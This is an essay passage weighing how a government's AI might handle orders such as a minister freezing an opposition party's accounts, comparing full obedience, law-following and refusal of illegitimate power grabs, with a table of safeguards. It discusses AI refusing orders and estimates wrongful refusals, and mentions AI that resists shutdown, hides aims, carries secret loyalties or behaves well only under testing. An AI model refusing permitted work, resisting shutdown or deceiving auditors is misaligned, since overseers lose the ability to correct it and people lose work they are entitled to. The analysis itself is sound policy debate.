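There are at least three rules a government's AI could follow when it receives an order. We can test them on the case of the minister who orders an AI to freeze an opposition party's accounts three weeks before an election.

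An AI that always obeyed would freeze them. Full obedience has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the minister, whom voters or a court can punish. It also makes the AI easier to predict and correct. The Pentagon wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, so it did not formally ask for full obedience. But if officials alone decide what is lawful and the AI never questions them, the result is much the same.

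The objection is that full obedience fails when the person giving the orders is misusing power. Voters can't easily punish a minister who has stopped his opponents from campaigning. Until now, he would have needed officials to help him do that, and they might have refused.

A "law-following AI", as the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues call it, would check whether the minister had legal authority and refuse if he didn't. This would hold an AI to no higher standard than a country's officials already have to meet, and a legislature would set the limits instead of a company. Davidson and colleagues also want both government contracts and developers' instructions to their models to require that AI systems follow the law.

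But laws are often unclear, and a minister can usually find a lawyer who agrees with him. The AI would need some way to choose between the ministry's legal advice and its own reading of the law. It could treat court rulings as final, but a case may take months, and the election is in three weeks.

Rulers can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. After that, an AI that followed only the latest statute would have had few grounds to refuse his orders. It might have been a better check on the Nazis earlier, when they were still beating and locking up their opponents without much regard for the law.

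The remaining option is an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the order is legal. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, includes such a rule. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the rule even to requests from Anthropic. The minister does badly on all three criteria that Claude should consider when judging whether power is legitimate: whether people are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

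Davidson and colleagues propose a related rule for AI that helps build other AI. Such AI should refuse to give the new systems secret loyalties or to help anyone bypass security. This rule is narrower, and it is easier to apply because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a secret loyalty.

The main objection is that people disagree about legitimacy. A supporter of the government might think that freezing the accounts protects the election from foreign money. If Claude decides, then Anthropic's view of a fair process influences the outcome in a country where nobody voted for Anthropic. The problem is worse if one model works in every ministry, because all its copies might refuse together. If a single model had been doing all the Justice Department's work when Nixon wanted the Watergate prosecutor dismissed, its refusal could have stopped everything.

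An AI that can refuse orders would also make mistakes. Suppose a government's AI receives a million orders a year, ten of which are part of an illegitimate attempt to gain power. If it refuses nine of those ten but also wrongly refuses one in 10,000 of the others, it will make nine correct refusals and about 100 wrongful ones each year. Wrongful refusals would cause some delays in a benefits office, but could cause deaths in air defence.

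Much therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. If the AI only declines and a person can take over, a mistaken refusal mostly causes delay. A real coup would be much harder, because the ruler would need people willing to do everything the AI had refused to do, a need that automation had removed. But this works only if the government has kept enough trained staff, and it suits tax audits better than urgent work such as missile defence.

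Anthropic's constitution also says that Claude may refuse openly, like a conscientious objector, but shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. An AI that could fight back whenever it judged an order illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement was bad. But a determined ruler can replace an AI that only refuses with a more compliant one. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from.

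Anthropic can't solve that problem alone. Its constitution covers only its general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A ruler could also retrain an open model. A rule on refusal would protect the public more reliably if a statute required it in every AI that a government uses for policing, tax or war, and if outsiders checked that it hadn't been removed.

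### Comparing the safeguards

Since no single rule deals with both a bad ruler and a bad AI, a government would need several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Helps against misuse? | Helps against misalignment? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes that limit what the government may do with AI | Yes | Only if they also require testing or limit the AI's access | The ruler ignores them or changes them |
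| Independent audits of models and their training | Yes, by finding secret loyalties or missing safeguards | Yes, by finding hidden aims | Auditors see too little, or the AI behaves well only during tests |
| Several suppliers | Yes, if no one person can direct all their systems | Partly, because one faulty model affects less of the government | The ruler picks the most compliant supplier, or all the models share a fault |
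| Training AI to do what its operator wants | No, and it may make misuse easier | Yes | The wrong person becomes the operator |
| Training AI to refuse illegal or illegitimate orders | Yes | Little, and it could make a badly trained AI harder to direct | The AI misjudges an order, or somebody retrains it |
| Human sign-off | Yes, if the person can safely refuse | Yes, if the person has the time and evidence to check | The person approves everything |

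Audits and human sign-off are the only safeguards here that clearly address both dangers, and both are easy to do badly. Israeli officers reportedly signed off on Lavender's targets after about 20 seconds each. A contract that requires human sign-off should therefore also specify how long a reviewer has for each case, what evidence she sees and who protects her job if she says no.
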